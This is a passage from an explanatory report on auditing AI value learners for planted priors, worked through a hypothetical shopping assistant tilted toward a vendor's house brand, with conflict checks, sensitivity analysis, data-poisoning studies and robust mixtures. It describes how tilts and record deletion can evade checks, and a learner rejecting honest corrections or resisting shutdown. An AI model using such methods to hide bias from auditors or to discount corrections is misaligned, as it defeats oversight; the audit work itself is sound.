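Averaging the rate at which the logarithm of the prior changes with γ over the posterior gives the same number and is usually easier to compute. The checker calibrates S with datasets simulated from the prior predictive distribution, as in the divergence check. The parameter γ only defines the test, so nobody has to believe in the larger family.

For the assistant with 100 evenly split choices, let γ shift the prior's centre. The score is then the posterior mean minus the prior mean, divided by the prior's variance, or (3 − 6)/1 = −3. Under the prior's own predictions, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so −3 is 4.24 standard deviations below zero. The conflict is the same size as in the basic check, but the score's negative sign also indicates that the data would be more probable if the prior's centre were lower.

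The choice of expansion makes no difference for a single quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, because shifting the prior and widening it give the same two-sided p-value. It matters a good deal when there are several quantities. In one of Nott and colleagues' examples, data fall into three categories and the prior favours equal shares. One expansion thickens the tails of the whole prior, and another shifts weight towards the first category alone. In simulations, the check based on each expansion was better at detecting the kind of conflict it was designed for.

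They also used data from a photon experiment in which three detectors recorded 1,802, 315 and 303 detections. They cut these counts to about a tenth, 180, 31 and 30, because a conflict with the prior matters less when data are plentiful. A prior that assumed a symmetrical apparatus failed a check aimed at asymmetry, with a p-value of 0.00004. The apparatus was asymmetrical, and a prior that assumed the correct geometry gave a p-value of 0.56.

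The approach is less useful when a model has more parameters than observations. In regression simulations of this kind, the score check did worse than a rival test. Nott and colleagues think this is partly because such a model can fit the data perfectly, which leaves no basis for criticising the model, let alone its prior.

### Score checks across several sources

Yang, Nott and Presanis combine the two ideas in *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*. They fit the model without the suspect source and draw plausible values of the quantities that link that source to the rest. For each draw, they fit the suspect source's part of the model with the linking quantities held fixed, draw one value of that source's own parameter, and compute a score in the chosen direction. They then get a p-value by comparing this score with others simulated from the unexpanded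 prior. They combine the p-values from different draws with methods designed for dependent tests.

Yang, Nott and Presanis simulated five groups of ten observations and moved the mean of one group away from the others. The half-Cauchy test, one of their combination methods, gave that group a p-value of 0.020 when its mean was moved to 15 and 0.003 when it was moved to 20, while no other group fell below 0.85. Node-splitting gave the shifted group 0.057 and 0.004. They then simulated 30 groups of 50 observations and moved the means of three groups to 20. The half-Cauchy test gave those three 0.042, 0.052 and 0.036, so one narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold, while node-splitting put all three below 0.05. They do not claim that their method is better on examples this simple.

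The score check's advantage is clearer in their model of influenza severity, which combines British data on doctors' consultations, hospital admissions, intensive care and deaths. Node-splitting was hard to apply because the quantities in some parts of the model could not be estimated once those parts were separated from the rest. The score check, which tested for extra variability between one level of severity and the next, pointed to the intensive-care data. For people aged 65 and over, the check's two combined figures were 0.034 and 0.058. The deaths data showed no sign of conflict at any age. In two datasets simulated without conflict, no figure fell below 0.17.

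Even so, the team can't tell whether anything is wrong with the intensive-care data, or what it might be. The conflict might come from informative priors elsewhere in the model, or from these data having only two broad age bands. The team also advises against fixed thresholds, since strong conflicts give very small figures but sources without any conflict can also fall below 0.25. The meaning of the expansion parameter can be unclear outside simple cases. The checker also has to choose the direction of the test, and a test in a badly chosen direction can miss the tilt.

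### A small tilt spread over 100 values

Choosing the right direction matters most when a planter spreads a small tilt across many estimates. The following example is an original calculation. Suppose the assistant estimates the house-brand premium in 100 product categories, and in each one a planted prior sits above the rest of the evidence by half a standard error of the comparison. Each category's conflict score, assumed independent of the others, then averages 0.5 instead of 0.

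A two-sided test of a single category at the 5% level fires with probability

P(|Z + 0.5| > 1.96) ≈ 0.08

where Z is a standard normal variable. A checker who tests every category can expect about 8 alarms, compared with 5 if the prior were honest. Chance alone moves the count by two or three, so the difference is easy to miss.

A joint chi-square test adds up the squares of the 100 scores. With an honest prior, the total averages 100 and exceeds the test's threshold of 124.3 5% of the time. The tilt shifts each score by 0.5, which raises the average total by 100 × 0.5² = 25 to 125, so the test detects the tilt about half the time.

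A test aimed at the vendor adds the scores themselves, signs included, and divides by √100. Its expected value is

100 × 0.5 / 10 = 5

and it fires 99.9% of the time. Both of these tests are score checks. If the priors are bell-shaped and all the spreads are equal, widening every prior together leads to the sum of squares, and sliding every centre towards the vendor leads to the plain sum.

The aimed test does badly if the planter instead puts the whole tilt into one category. The table compares the two cases, with the same sum of squared tilts in each. The test of the largest score uses a stricter threshold because it makes 100 comparisons.

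| Test | Half a standard error in all 100 categories | Five standard errors in one category |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single score | 14% | 94% |
| Sum of squares | 50% | 50% |
| Sum in the vendor's direction | 99.9% | 8% |

*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (2010) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. Tests like the sum of squares are close to optimal when many values carry an effect, and tests of the largest score are optimal only when very few do.

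A checker who knows the likely beneficiary therefore has a large advantage, but the guess about direction has to be roughly right. If the tilt raises the premium in 80 categories and lowers it in 20, the expected score falls to 3 and the aimed test detects the tilt 85% of the time. With a 60 to 40 split, the expected score is 1 and the detection rate is only 17%. Having several suspects is a smaller problem, because a checker could run aimed tests for 50 possible beneficiaries, tighten the threshold to compensate, and still catch the original tilt about 96% of the time.

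### False alarms and missed conflicts

Without a correction for the number of tests, a large set of tests will flag honest sources. Presanis and colleagues split a growth model of 30 rats at each rat in turn, testing that rat against the rest of the model. Two rats had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce one or two. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which raises the lower of the two from 0.003 to 0.09.

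Simple corrections can be too strict when the tests overlap, as when several splits share the same data. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues, 2017) therefore compares each score with the distribution of the largest score, allowing for the correlations between tests. In a model of HIV in Poland, this adjustment raised the p-value for an upper limit on the number of diagnosed cases from 0.008 to 0.175. A joint test still gave 0.001, so there was good evidence of a conflict somewhere in the model but much weaker evidence about where it was.

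The likely cause in that model was a prior that nobody had written down. The analysts had given flat priors to three proportions: the share of men in the group at risk, the share of those men with HIV, and the share of infections already diagnosed. But the number of diagnosed cases depends on the product of these proportions, and flat priors on each do not imply a flat prior on the product. The data fell far out in the lower tail of the implied prior.

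The result also depends on how the checker splits the evidence. In an analysis of 24 trials of stop-smoking programmes, one split gave a 94.7% probability of no conflict, and two others gave 23.4% and 27.4%. A split can reveal a disagreement only if the conflicting pieces of evidence fall on opposite sides of it. Presanis and colleagues recommend testing throughout the model instead of relying on one overall result, which means correcting for more tests.

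### Sources that share an origin

All these comparisons are less useful when sources share the same errors. Suppose the vendor wrote the survey questions as well as the prior, and both now indicate a premium of 6 points, while choices and corrections indicate 0. With standard errors of 1 as before, all four splits score 3.46, so the scores don't distinguish the prior from the other sources. If the vendor's software also decides which swaps count as corrections, three sources may indicate 6. Users' choices then score 5.20 and the other three sources 1.73 each, so node-splitting flags the only source the vendor didn't influence.

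Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty in their own work. They want a learner to act on whatever its sources agree on, which may be a problem if the sources agree on something undesirable.

Language models are a likely cause of shared errors, because a developer may use one to interpret typed requests and another to label corrections. The evidence that models share errors comes from factual questions and grading, so it applies to estimates of human values only by analogy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models.

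Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. If k sources are equally reliable and each pair of them has errors with correlation ρ, they carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

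Using models from different developers can reduce some biases. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much a judge model favours models trained on text from a related model. The bias averaged 8.9% when the judge and the model that wrote the text belonged to the same series, and 2.8% when they belonged to different series.

For shared factual errors the benefit is much smaller. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models by reading their verdicts on true and false claims from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, it rose slightly. The reason lies in the formula for shared errors,

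P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Diversity reduces only ρ, and a more diverse partner that makes more mistakes can cancel the gain.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave both models a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. A source biased towards the vendor would probably be consistent too, affirming that users prefer the house brand and denying that they prefer its rival.

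Shared errors also weaken the aimed test over 100 categories, because every comparison relies on the same human model. If errors in that model give the scores a correlation of 0.1, the spread of their scaled sum rises from 1 to 3.3, and an honest prior would fail at the usual threshold about 55% of the time. Raising the threshold to bring false alarms back to 5% leaves only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the planted tilt. Adding more categories without limit would raise that chance to only about 35%.

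## Measuring how far the prior moves the conclusion

In a new product category, with only about three choices to learn from, the vendor's prior passes the conflict check and the shopping assistant estimates a premium of 5.84 points. Comparing sources doesn't help either, because three choices are too few to show a clear conflict with any source. A checker can still use sensitivity analysis, which means changing an assumption, here the prior, within a stated range and recording how far the conclusion moves.

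### Replacing one prior with a class of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis replaces the single prior with a class of priors, updates each one on the same data and reports the range of conclusions. The usual reason for doing this is that an expert's knowledge rarely determines exactly one prior, so some features of any single choice are arbitrary (Wang, Evans and Nott, 2025, *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*). The method also suits an auditor because the class can include priors a neutral party might have chosen.

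The simplest class of priors for the assistant has a spread of 1 point and a centre anywhere from 0 to 6. After three choices, the estimated premium ranges from 0 to 5.84 points, so it depends almost entirely on the choice of prior. After 100 evenly split choices the range is 0 to 3, and after 10,000 it is 0 to 0.06.

Statisticians also use more general classes. The ε-contamination class contains every prior of the form

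(1 − ε) × π + ε × q

where π is the stated prior, q is any distribution at all, and ε is the share of the prior that the checker is willing to doubt. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, quotes exact formulas for the resulting range of any posterior probability. For an event A, such as "the premium is above 2 points", they are

lowest = P₀ / (1 + ε L_out / ((1 − ε) Z))

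highest = ((1 − ε) Z P₀ + ε L_in) / ((1 − ε) Z + ε L_in)

Here P₀ is the posterior probability of A under π, and Z is the average likelihood of the data under π. L_in and L_out are the highest likelihoods among the values inside and outside A. The extremes occur when q puts all its weight on the best-fitting value inside A or the best-fitting value outside A.

The density ratio class limits the shape of the prior instead. It contains every prior that, before rescaling, fits between a lower function l and an upper function u. The lowest and highest probabilities of A are

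lowest = ∫_A l / (∫_A l + ∫_not A u)

highest = ∫_A u / (∫_A u + ∫_not A l)

To update the whole class, the checker multiplies l and u by the likelihood and reapplies the same formulas. Wang and colleagues cite a 1992 proof by Wasserman that only density ratio classes keep their form both when updated and when an analyst averages out the parameters that don't matter. If u is ten times l everywhere, no prior in the class can change the odds of any event by more than a factor of ten in either direction, however much data arrives.

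The table below gives original calculations of the probability that the premium is above 2 points. The users' choices split evenly in every row, and both general classes are built around the vendor's prior.

| Number of choices | Vendor's prior alone | 5% contamination | Density ratios within tenfold | Centre from 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 | over 99.9% | 92% to over 99.9% | over 99.9% throughout | 2% to over 99.9% |
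| 100 | 92% | 0.2% to 99.9% | 54% to 99% | 0.2% to 92% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 100 choices, doubting only 5% of the prior makes the answer almost completely uncertain. The vendor's prior makes an even split so improbable that any small component that fits the data better dominates the posterior. With three choices, however, both general classes look reassuring, because there is so little data that a 5% doubt about the prior remains a small doubt about the conclusion. Only the class that includes a centre of 0 reveals the problem.

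A checker who suspects a planted prior should build the class of priors around what a disinterested party might have believed. A class built around the suspect prior can leave out the honest alternatives and so produce a narrow range of conclusions, which a vendor that chooses its own class could report as evidence of robustness.

### Making the prior slightly stronger or weaker

Analysts seldom report sensitivity, partly because refitting a model under many priors takes time. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) offer a faster check in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*. They raise the prior to a power α close to 1, which strengthens the prior if α is above 1 and weakens it if α is below 1. This keeps the centre of a bell-shaped prior and divides its spread by √α. They then do the same to the likelihood, which is roughly like adding or removing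 observations.

The check doesn't require refitting the model. Most Bayesian software represents a posterior as a few thousand random draws, and the check weights each draw by its prior density raised to the power α − 1. The program then measures the distance between the reweighted and original draws on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates how much that distance grows per doubling of α. Kallioinen and colleagues treat a rate of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard bell curve, that corresponds to the mean shifting by about 0.3 standard deviations, or the spread changing by about 30%.

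The combination of results suggests a cause. If only the likelihood affects the conclusion, the data dominate, as most analysts hope. If both the prior and the likelihood affect it, the prior and the data probably conflict. If the prior affects it much more than the likelihood does, the data are weak compared with the prior.

For the assistant with 100 choices, doubling the prior's α raises the estimated premium from 3 to 4 points, and doubling the likelihood's α lowers it to 2. Opposite movements like these are typical of a conflict between the prior and the likelihood. With three choices, doubling the prior's α moves the estimate only from 5.84 to 5.92, but it narrows the posterior's spread by 29%, while doubling the likelihood's α changes the spread by about 1%. A checker who looked only at the estimate could miss how much the conclusion depends on the prior.

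One case study of power-scaling found an accidental conflict between the prior and the data in an ordinary regression. The model predicted body fat from 13 characteristics, including age, weight and wrist circumference, and gave every coefficient the same modest-looking prior. The estimates all seemed reasonable. Power-scaling gave the wrist coefficient a prior sensitivity of 0.12 and a likelihood sensitivity of 0.09, while no other coefficient had a prior sensitivity above 0.03. Wrists vary far less than abdomens, so a prior that was vague for the abdomen was quite restrictive for the wrist. Rescaling the priors moved the wrist coefficient from −1.45 to −1.86 and reduced its prior sensitivity to zero.

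The method can miss planted assumptions. It cannot move a prior's centre alone, so it doesn't test the neutral prior centred on 0. Raising a flat prior to any power leaves it flat, so if the vendor combines the tilted layout assumption with a flat prior, the result would look like a healthy case in which the data dominate. A strong planted prior can also look like a shortage of data. In one of the team's simulations, increasing the conflict between the prior and the data eventually made the likelihood sensitivity fall, because the prior had started to overwhelm the data.

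### Influence without conflict

A prior can have a strong effect on a conclusion or almost none, whether or not it conflicts with the data. All four combinations occur in the assistant, with evenly split choices and a prior centred on 6 in each case.

| | Prior passes the conflict check | Prior fails the conflict check |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion depends heavily on the prior | About 3 choices, spread of 1: estimate 5.84 | 100 choices, spread of 1: estimate 3.00 |
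| Conclusion hardly depends on the prior | 100 choices, spread of 6: estimate 0.16 | 10,000 choices, spread of 1: estimate 0.06 |

Only sensitivity analysis detects the problem in the top left cell. The effect can be so large there because, under the earlier bound, a shift of almost two standard errors can go undetected, and with three choices one standard error is 6 points. In the bottom right cell, only a conflict check is useful. The prior does no harm in that category, but the vendor may be using it in others.

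Whether a conclusion counts as depending on the prior is partly a matter of the scale used to measure the change. After 10,000 choices, the posterior is so narrow that power-scaling would probably flag the prior even though the prior moves the estimate by only 0.06 points. Kallioinen and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold to what counts as a meaningful change in the particular model. For a shopping assistant, a meaningful change would be one large enough to alter what it recommends.

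A positive result doesn't show that the prior is wrong. Suppose an honest analyst gives the assistant a prior centred on 0 with the same spread of 1. After three choices, doubling its α narrows the posterior by the same 29%, so the honest prior appears as influential as the planted one. If users would in fact pay 6 points more, the vendor's prior is correct, but the sensitivity results are the same. Nor do the results change with whether the vendor disclosed the number or hid it.

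An auditor can, however, use sensitivity analysis to decide where to look. If the premium hardly changes in thirty categories but changes by 5 points in ten others, the auditor can concentrate on those ten and ask who set the prior, when, and on what evidence.

### When a tiny change can produce any conclusion

For some problems, worst-case sensitivity to the prior is as high as it can be. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2015), Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan consider an analyst who uses an ordinary model and prior to estimate a feature of an unknown distribution, such as its average, from repeated measurements. They then allow every distribution in the model to change by a small amount α and look at all the priors this permits.

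Their theorem applies if, under every distribution in the model, the probability of a measurement landing within distance δ of any given point shrinks to zero as δ does. Most models of continuous quantities meet this condition. For any α above zero, once the measurements are precise enough, the range of posterior estimates is at least as wide as the range of values possible under the original prior. This holds for any data and any number of observations.

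A second theorem applies when a checker specifies only some features of the prior. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2018) illustrates it with an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The checker states a prior for the distribution's average, the average of its squared values, and so on up to any finite number of such moments. As the measurements become more precise, the posterior estimates of the average that are consistent with this information come to cover the entire interval.

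These results depend on what "small" means. Owhadi and colleagues mostly use total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They also use the Prokhorov metric, which treats outcomes as similar if they lie close together. A change that is tiny by either measure can still alter the probability of the data the analyst observed by a large factor.

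In their example, the only measurement is 0.5, and the original model gives a posterior average of 0.5. The altered model is almost identical, except that for all parameter values below 0.999, it cuts the probability density by a factor of a billion in a very narrow gap around 0.5. The observation then rules out nearly all of those values, and the posterior average jumps to almost 1.

Small errors in a model don't change the conclusion much when there are only a few possible outcomes. Suppose a bag contains 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads, and a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row. The probability that it is the trick coin is 0.91. An analyst who thinks the bag holds 100 coins, and hasn't noticed that the "fair" ones land tails 51% of the time, still gets 0.91. A fair coin lands heads half the time, so a change of one percentage point can't make heads nearly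 impossible. But an exact measurement such as 0.500 has such a low probability that a change of the same size can reduce it to zero.

The shopping assistant's choices have two outcomes and one unknown premium, so its estimate isn't brittle in this sense. It's less clear whether an estimate based on typed requests would be. There are finitely many possible requests, but any exact sentence is very improbable, so typed requests may be closer to precise measurements than to coin flips.

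A small change to the assistant's prior can still greatly change its conclusion if the prior rules out the truth. Suppose the vendor's prior gives no probability to premiums below 4, and a second prior is the same except for a 0.1% chance that the premium is exactly 0. After 200 evenly split choices, an assistant with the vendor's prior still reports a premium of at least 4 points, while one with the second prior is more than 99.9% sure that the premium is 0. *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* (2014), by Owhadi and Scovel, proves a general theorem about this kind of failure. A conflict check would catch the vendor's prior here, because an even split over 200 choices is very unlikely if the premium is 4 or more.

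#### Disputes over what counts as a small change

The main reply to the theorems concerns how to measure closeness. Sprungk proves that when the likelihood is scaled to peak at 1, the posterior shifts in total variation by at most 2/Z times as much as the prior. He measures changes to the model by how much they alter the log-likelihood of the observed data, averaged over the prior. By that standard, the altered model in the example isn't close to the original, because it lowers the log-likelihood by about 21 for 99.9% of parameter values.

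Sprungk's bound is reassuring only when Z is fairly large. For the assistant with 100 evenly split choices, 2/Z is about 2.8 under a neutral prior centred on 0 and about 23,000 under the vendor's, which is too large to guarantee anything. More data can also loosen the bound, since after 10,000 choices even the neutral prior's factor is about 20. Sprungk explains that as the posterior concentrates, smaller and smaller changes to the prior are enough to remove the region around the truth.

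*Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) changes the updating rule instead. The learner conditions on the true data being close to the observed data, as measured by relative entropy. In practice, this means raising the likelihood to a power below 1, which protects against a slightly wrong model but also gives the prior more weight. Halving the likelihood's α for the assistant with 100 choices raises the estimated premium from 3 to 4 points, so a defence against errors in the human model can increase the influence of a planted prior.

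Owhadi and colleagues anticipate the objection that their worst-case priors are contrived to fit the data, and answer that every worst-case sensitivity analysis picks its priors that way. They also show that excluding priors that make the data improbable doesn't solve the problem. In one example, the highest possible estimate before seeing the data is 0.5. If the probability of the data may differ from a reference value by up to a factor of 2 in either direction, the highest posterior estimate is 0.8. With a factor of 10, it is 0.99. If no variation is allowed, it stays at 0.5, but then the analyst can't learn anything from the data.

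A vendor that fixes its prior and human model before any choices arrive can't tailor them to those choices, so an auditor can prevent such tailoring by requiring a record of both dated before the choices. The theorems also suggest that an auditor shouldn't accept a complicated model merely because the vendor shows that it is within 1% of a neutral one in total variation.

### How few observations hold up a conclusion

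A conclusion can depend just as heavily on a few data points. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) describes a check by Broderick, Giordano and Meager that estimates how few observations an analyst would have to remove to change a conclusion. The check scores each observation's influence once, using the full dataset. Nguyen and colleagues later extended it to Bayesian models fitted by random sampling.

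The effect of a prior can also be expressed as the number of lost observations that would move the estimate equally far. With 100 choices, the vendor's prior moved the estimated premium from 0 to 3 points. With a flat prior, losing 23 of the 50 records in which users chose the rival would have had about the same effect. Losing far fewer records can change a decision. If the assistant lists the house brand first whenever the estimate is above zero, an even split puts the estimate exactly at zero, and losing one record of a user choosing the rival is enough to change the order.

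Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, studied what an adversary could achieve by deleting or duplicating real records. One dataset came from a trial in Mexico that offered microcredit to some of 16,560 businesses. The original analysis estimated the average effect on profit at −4.71, with a 95% interval that just included zero, so it gave no good reason to expand the programme. After changes to 20 records, 0.12% of the total, the estimate was 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43, which would probably have led a policymaker to the opposite conclusion.

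They also showed that tampering can be selective. In data on 404 homes, altering about 7% of the records reduced the estimated effect of the number of rooms on price from 3.2 to 0.8, while the estimate for a home's age hardly changed. An auditor who checked only the age estimate would have found nothing unusual.

Naveiro and colleagues targeted a decision directly. In their example, a regulator uses radon measurements from 919 Minnesota homes to decide whether to require treatment of a new home in Lake County. Treatment cost 2,000, and the model put the expected health cost of doing nothing at 2,188, so the regulator should have required treatment. Removing seven homes from the data lowered the expected health cost to 1,976 and reversed the decision. None of the seven was in Lake County, but removing them affected the result there because the model estimates each county partly from the others.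 A value learner that pools information across product categories could have the same weakness, although neither team tested one.

The margin in that example was small, and the researchers chose Lake County for that reason. A clearer result was harder to undo. In a survey of 152 soil sites along the river Meuse, frequent flooding was associated with more zinc (estimate 0.42, interval 0.18 to 0.66). Removing 20 sites (13%), which weren't just the obvious outliers, cut the estimate to 0.05 and widened the interval to between −0.21 and 0.30.

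Naveiro and colleagues point out that the same calculations can be used to audit how robust a Bayesian decision is, and Carreau and colleagues also suggest this use. In the soil survey, a method that ranked sites only once, much like the earlier influence check, failed to bring the flooding effect to zero even after removing 40 sites. Methods that recalculated as they went came close after removing 20. An auditor who relies on a single ranking may therefore overestimate how robust a result is.

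As with priors, fragility isn't evidence of tampering, because noisy but honest data can be just as fragile. These audits cover only the records that remain. If the vendor has deleted records of purchases of rival products, the surviving choices will agree with its 6-point prior and the conflict check will pass. To discover the deletion, an auditor would need a separate record of the sales, such as the payment processor's.

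## What a learner does after it finds a conflict

A learner that finds a conflict between its prior and people's evidence can keep the prior, weaken it, drop it, collect more evidence, or report the conflict to people. With 100 evenly split choices, the shopping assistant estimates a premium of 3 points if it keeps the vendor's prior. Weakening the prior by doubling its spread cuts the estimate to 1.2, and dropping the prior cuts it to 0. If the assistant keeps the prior but collects another 9,900 evenly split choices, the estimate falls to 0.06. Reporting the conflict doesn't change the estimate until somebody acts on the report.

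Nott and colleagues argue that the right response depends on why the conflict arose. In their example, analysts base a prior on an earlier experiment, find that it conflicts with new data, and discover that someone misreported the earlier results. Replacing the prior with a corrected one is uncontroversial there. But a conflict alone doesn't show whether the prior or the data is wrong, so an assistant that has only the p-value needs a rule its designers chose in advance. Nott and colleagues describe one such rule, proposed by Evans and Jang. The analyst lists progressively weaker priors before seeing the data, then moves down the list until the conflict disappears.

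### Heavy tails and which source gives way

Some learners resolve conflicts without any separate rule, because the shapes of their distributions determine which source they follow. The statistician Philip Dawid showed in 1973 how this works for a single observation very far from the prior, and Anthony O'Hagan extended the analysis in 1979. The outcome depends on the tails, meaning how quickly each distribution falls off far from its centre. When two sources disagree strongly, the learner discounts the one whose assumed distribution has heavier tails.

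The reason is visible in how hard each source pulls on the estimate, which is the slope of the logarithm of its density. At distance x from the centre, the pull is

bell curve: x / s²

Cauchy distribution: 2x / (s² + x²)

where s is the spread. The bell curve's pull grows without limit. The Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed curve, pulls hardest at distance s and then more and more weakly, because it treats very large errors as fairly common.

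The table below gives the assistant's estimate, calculated for this report, when users' choices indicate 0, the prior is centred on 6, and both have a spread of 1.

| | Bell curve for errors in the choices | Cauchy for errors in the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve prior | 3.00 | 5.65 |
| Cauchy prior | 0.35 | 3.00, with separate peaks near 0 and 6 |

The top right cell combines a light-tailed planted prior with an assumption that people often make large mistakes, and the assistant discards almost everything the choices indicate. The more strongly the choices contradict the prior, the less weight the assistant gives them. If they had indicated −14 instead of 0, the estimate would have been even closer to the prior, at 5.90. This effect requires mistakes that affect the whole batch of choices, such as those caused by a misleading price label, because independent mistakes would largely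 average out.

The vendor's figure of 6 is the same in all four cells, so an auditor who checks only the centre and spread of the prior will miss the difference. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues more generally that a prior over preferences is little use without a rule for updating it, and that choosing the rule is almost the entire problem.

Statisticians openly choose heavy tails to express how much they trust a source. In *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, Andrade and Omey (2012) say they use them to resolve conflicts in favour of the source they believe is more credible. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi recommend heavy-tailed priors for clinical trials because Bayes' theorem then discards an irrelevant prior automatically, and they say the usual light-tailed priors may be called "dogmatic". They also note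 that people may have a lot of prior information about a distribution's centre and spread but very little about its tails. An auditor will therefore seldom have facts that contradict the tails a planter chose.

*Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews 50 years of results and finds that the losing source is sometimes only partly rejected. It also says that existing proofs are far from covering models as complex as those in routine use, which would include most value learners.

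### Robust mixture priors

Clinical trials often use results from earlier patients so that fewer new patients must receive a placebo. Because the earlier patients may differ from the new ones, statisticians often use a robust mixture prior, which combines an informative part based on the old data with a broad part that assumes little. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) interprets the broad part's weight as the prior probability that the old data are not relevant.

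Bayes' rule updates the weights as well as the estimate. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, give the formula as

posterior odds = prior odds × f(y | informative part) / f(y | broad part)

where the odds are those of the informative part against the broad one, and f is how probable each part made the observed estimate y. If both parts are bell-shaped, each f is a bell curve whose variance is that part's own variance plus the squared standard error.

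Suppose the assistant gives a weight of 0.9 to the planted prior, which is centred on 6 with a spread of 1, and a weight of 0.1 to a broad prior centred on 0 with a spread of 10. Users' choices again indicate a premium of 0.

| | 100 choices (standard error 1) | About 3 choices (standard error 6) |
|---|---|---|
| f under the planted part | 0.000035 | 0.0403 |
| f under the broad part | 0.0397 | 0.0342 |
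| Posterior odds of the planted part | 0.0079 | 10.6 |
| Posterior weight of the planted part | 0.8% | 91% |
| Estimated premium | 0.02 | 5.3 |

The mixture removes the planted prior almost completely after 100 choices, but after three, the planted part has slightly more weight than it started with. This happens because the broad part spreads its probability so thinly that it predicts an estimate of 0 less well than the planted part does. If the choices keep splitting evenly, the same formula gives the planted part less than half the weight after about 26 choices and less than 5% after about 63.

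Making the broad part even broader leaves more weight on the planted part, though it seems more cautious. If the broad part's spread is 10,000 points instead of 10, the planted part keeps 89% of the weight after 100 choices. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. Ratta and colleagues show that it arises from fixing the weight without regard to the spread. They suggest asking experts which result would leave them 50% confident that the old data are relevant, then calculating the weight from the answer. For the assistant's original mixture with 100 choices, that result is about 1.9 points. An outsider can judge whether 1.9 points is reasonable much more easily than whether a weight of 0.9 is.

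Mixtures are weakest against moderate tilts. In a hypothetical trial with a target false-positive rate of 5%, Ratta and colleagues found that the rate reached about 16.5% at its worst, even with a well-chosen broad part. The assistant has the same weakness. After 100 choices, a planted prior centred on 3.3 would shift its estimate by 1.3 points, compared with 0.02 for one centred on 6. The ordinary conflict check would flag the prior centred on 3.3, with a p-value of 0.02, so the check is still useful alongside a mixture.

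Some newer methods use the data to set the weight. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) describes one that adds only as much of the broad part as the prior needs to pass a conflict check. With a two-sided check, the assistant would need about 5% after 100 choices, which would reduce the planted part to 1.6% of the posterior. After three choices, the vendor's prior passes without any of the broad part, so the method adds none and the estimate stays at 5.84. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) lists several other methods that tie the weight to the degree of conflict. They also can't respond to a conflict when the data are too sparse to show it.

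A mixture can also hide the conflict it resolves. After 100 choices, the p-value is about 0.00002 under the planted prior alone but about 0.10 under the whole mixture, because the broad part makes an even split unsurprising. The assistant's estimate is then accurate, but nobody learns about the planted prior. To prevent this, a checker should test the informative part separately, or the assistant should log that this part's weight fell from 90% to 0.8%.

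### Rejecting an honest correction

Rejecting whatever disagrees with the accumulated evidence works only if most of that evidence is sound. Suppose the planter used the tilted layout assumption, so the assistant interprets evenly split choices as a premium of 6. A consumer group then surveys shoppers and correctly reports a premium of 0, with a standard error of 1 point. The assistant assigns a 90% chance that such a report is relevant and a 10% chance that it is nearly worthless, with an error of about 10 points.

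If the survey arrives after three choices, the assistant puts the chance that the survey is relevant at 92% and lowers its estimate from 6 to about 0.5. If it arrives after 10,000 choices, the chance is about 2 in a million and the estimate stays at 6.00. The survey is equally accurate both times, but in the second case the assistant weighs the survey against 10,000 choices that it has misinterpreted in the same way.

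Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever order the evidence arrives in, so the problem is how much evidence the learner misinterprets, not lateness itself. But order also matters if the learner permanently deletes the evidence it rejects. If the consumer group later proved that the layout had no effect, the assistant could not reconsider the survey it had deleted.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a more severe version, in which a self-modifying system loses the ability to represent a concept such as consent because the concept didn't help it score well. Corrections about consent then look to the system like noise or isolated exceptions. The paper does not claim to have shown this in deployed systems.

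Accepting every correction would make the learner no safer, because the vendor could submit false ones. The mixture that makes it reject the honest survey would also make it reject a forged one.

### The off switch

The most important correction a person can make is to turn a system off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a system that wants to serve a person would allow this. In the game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

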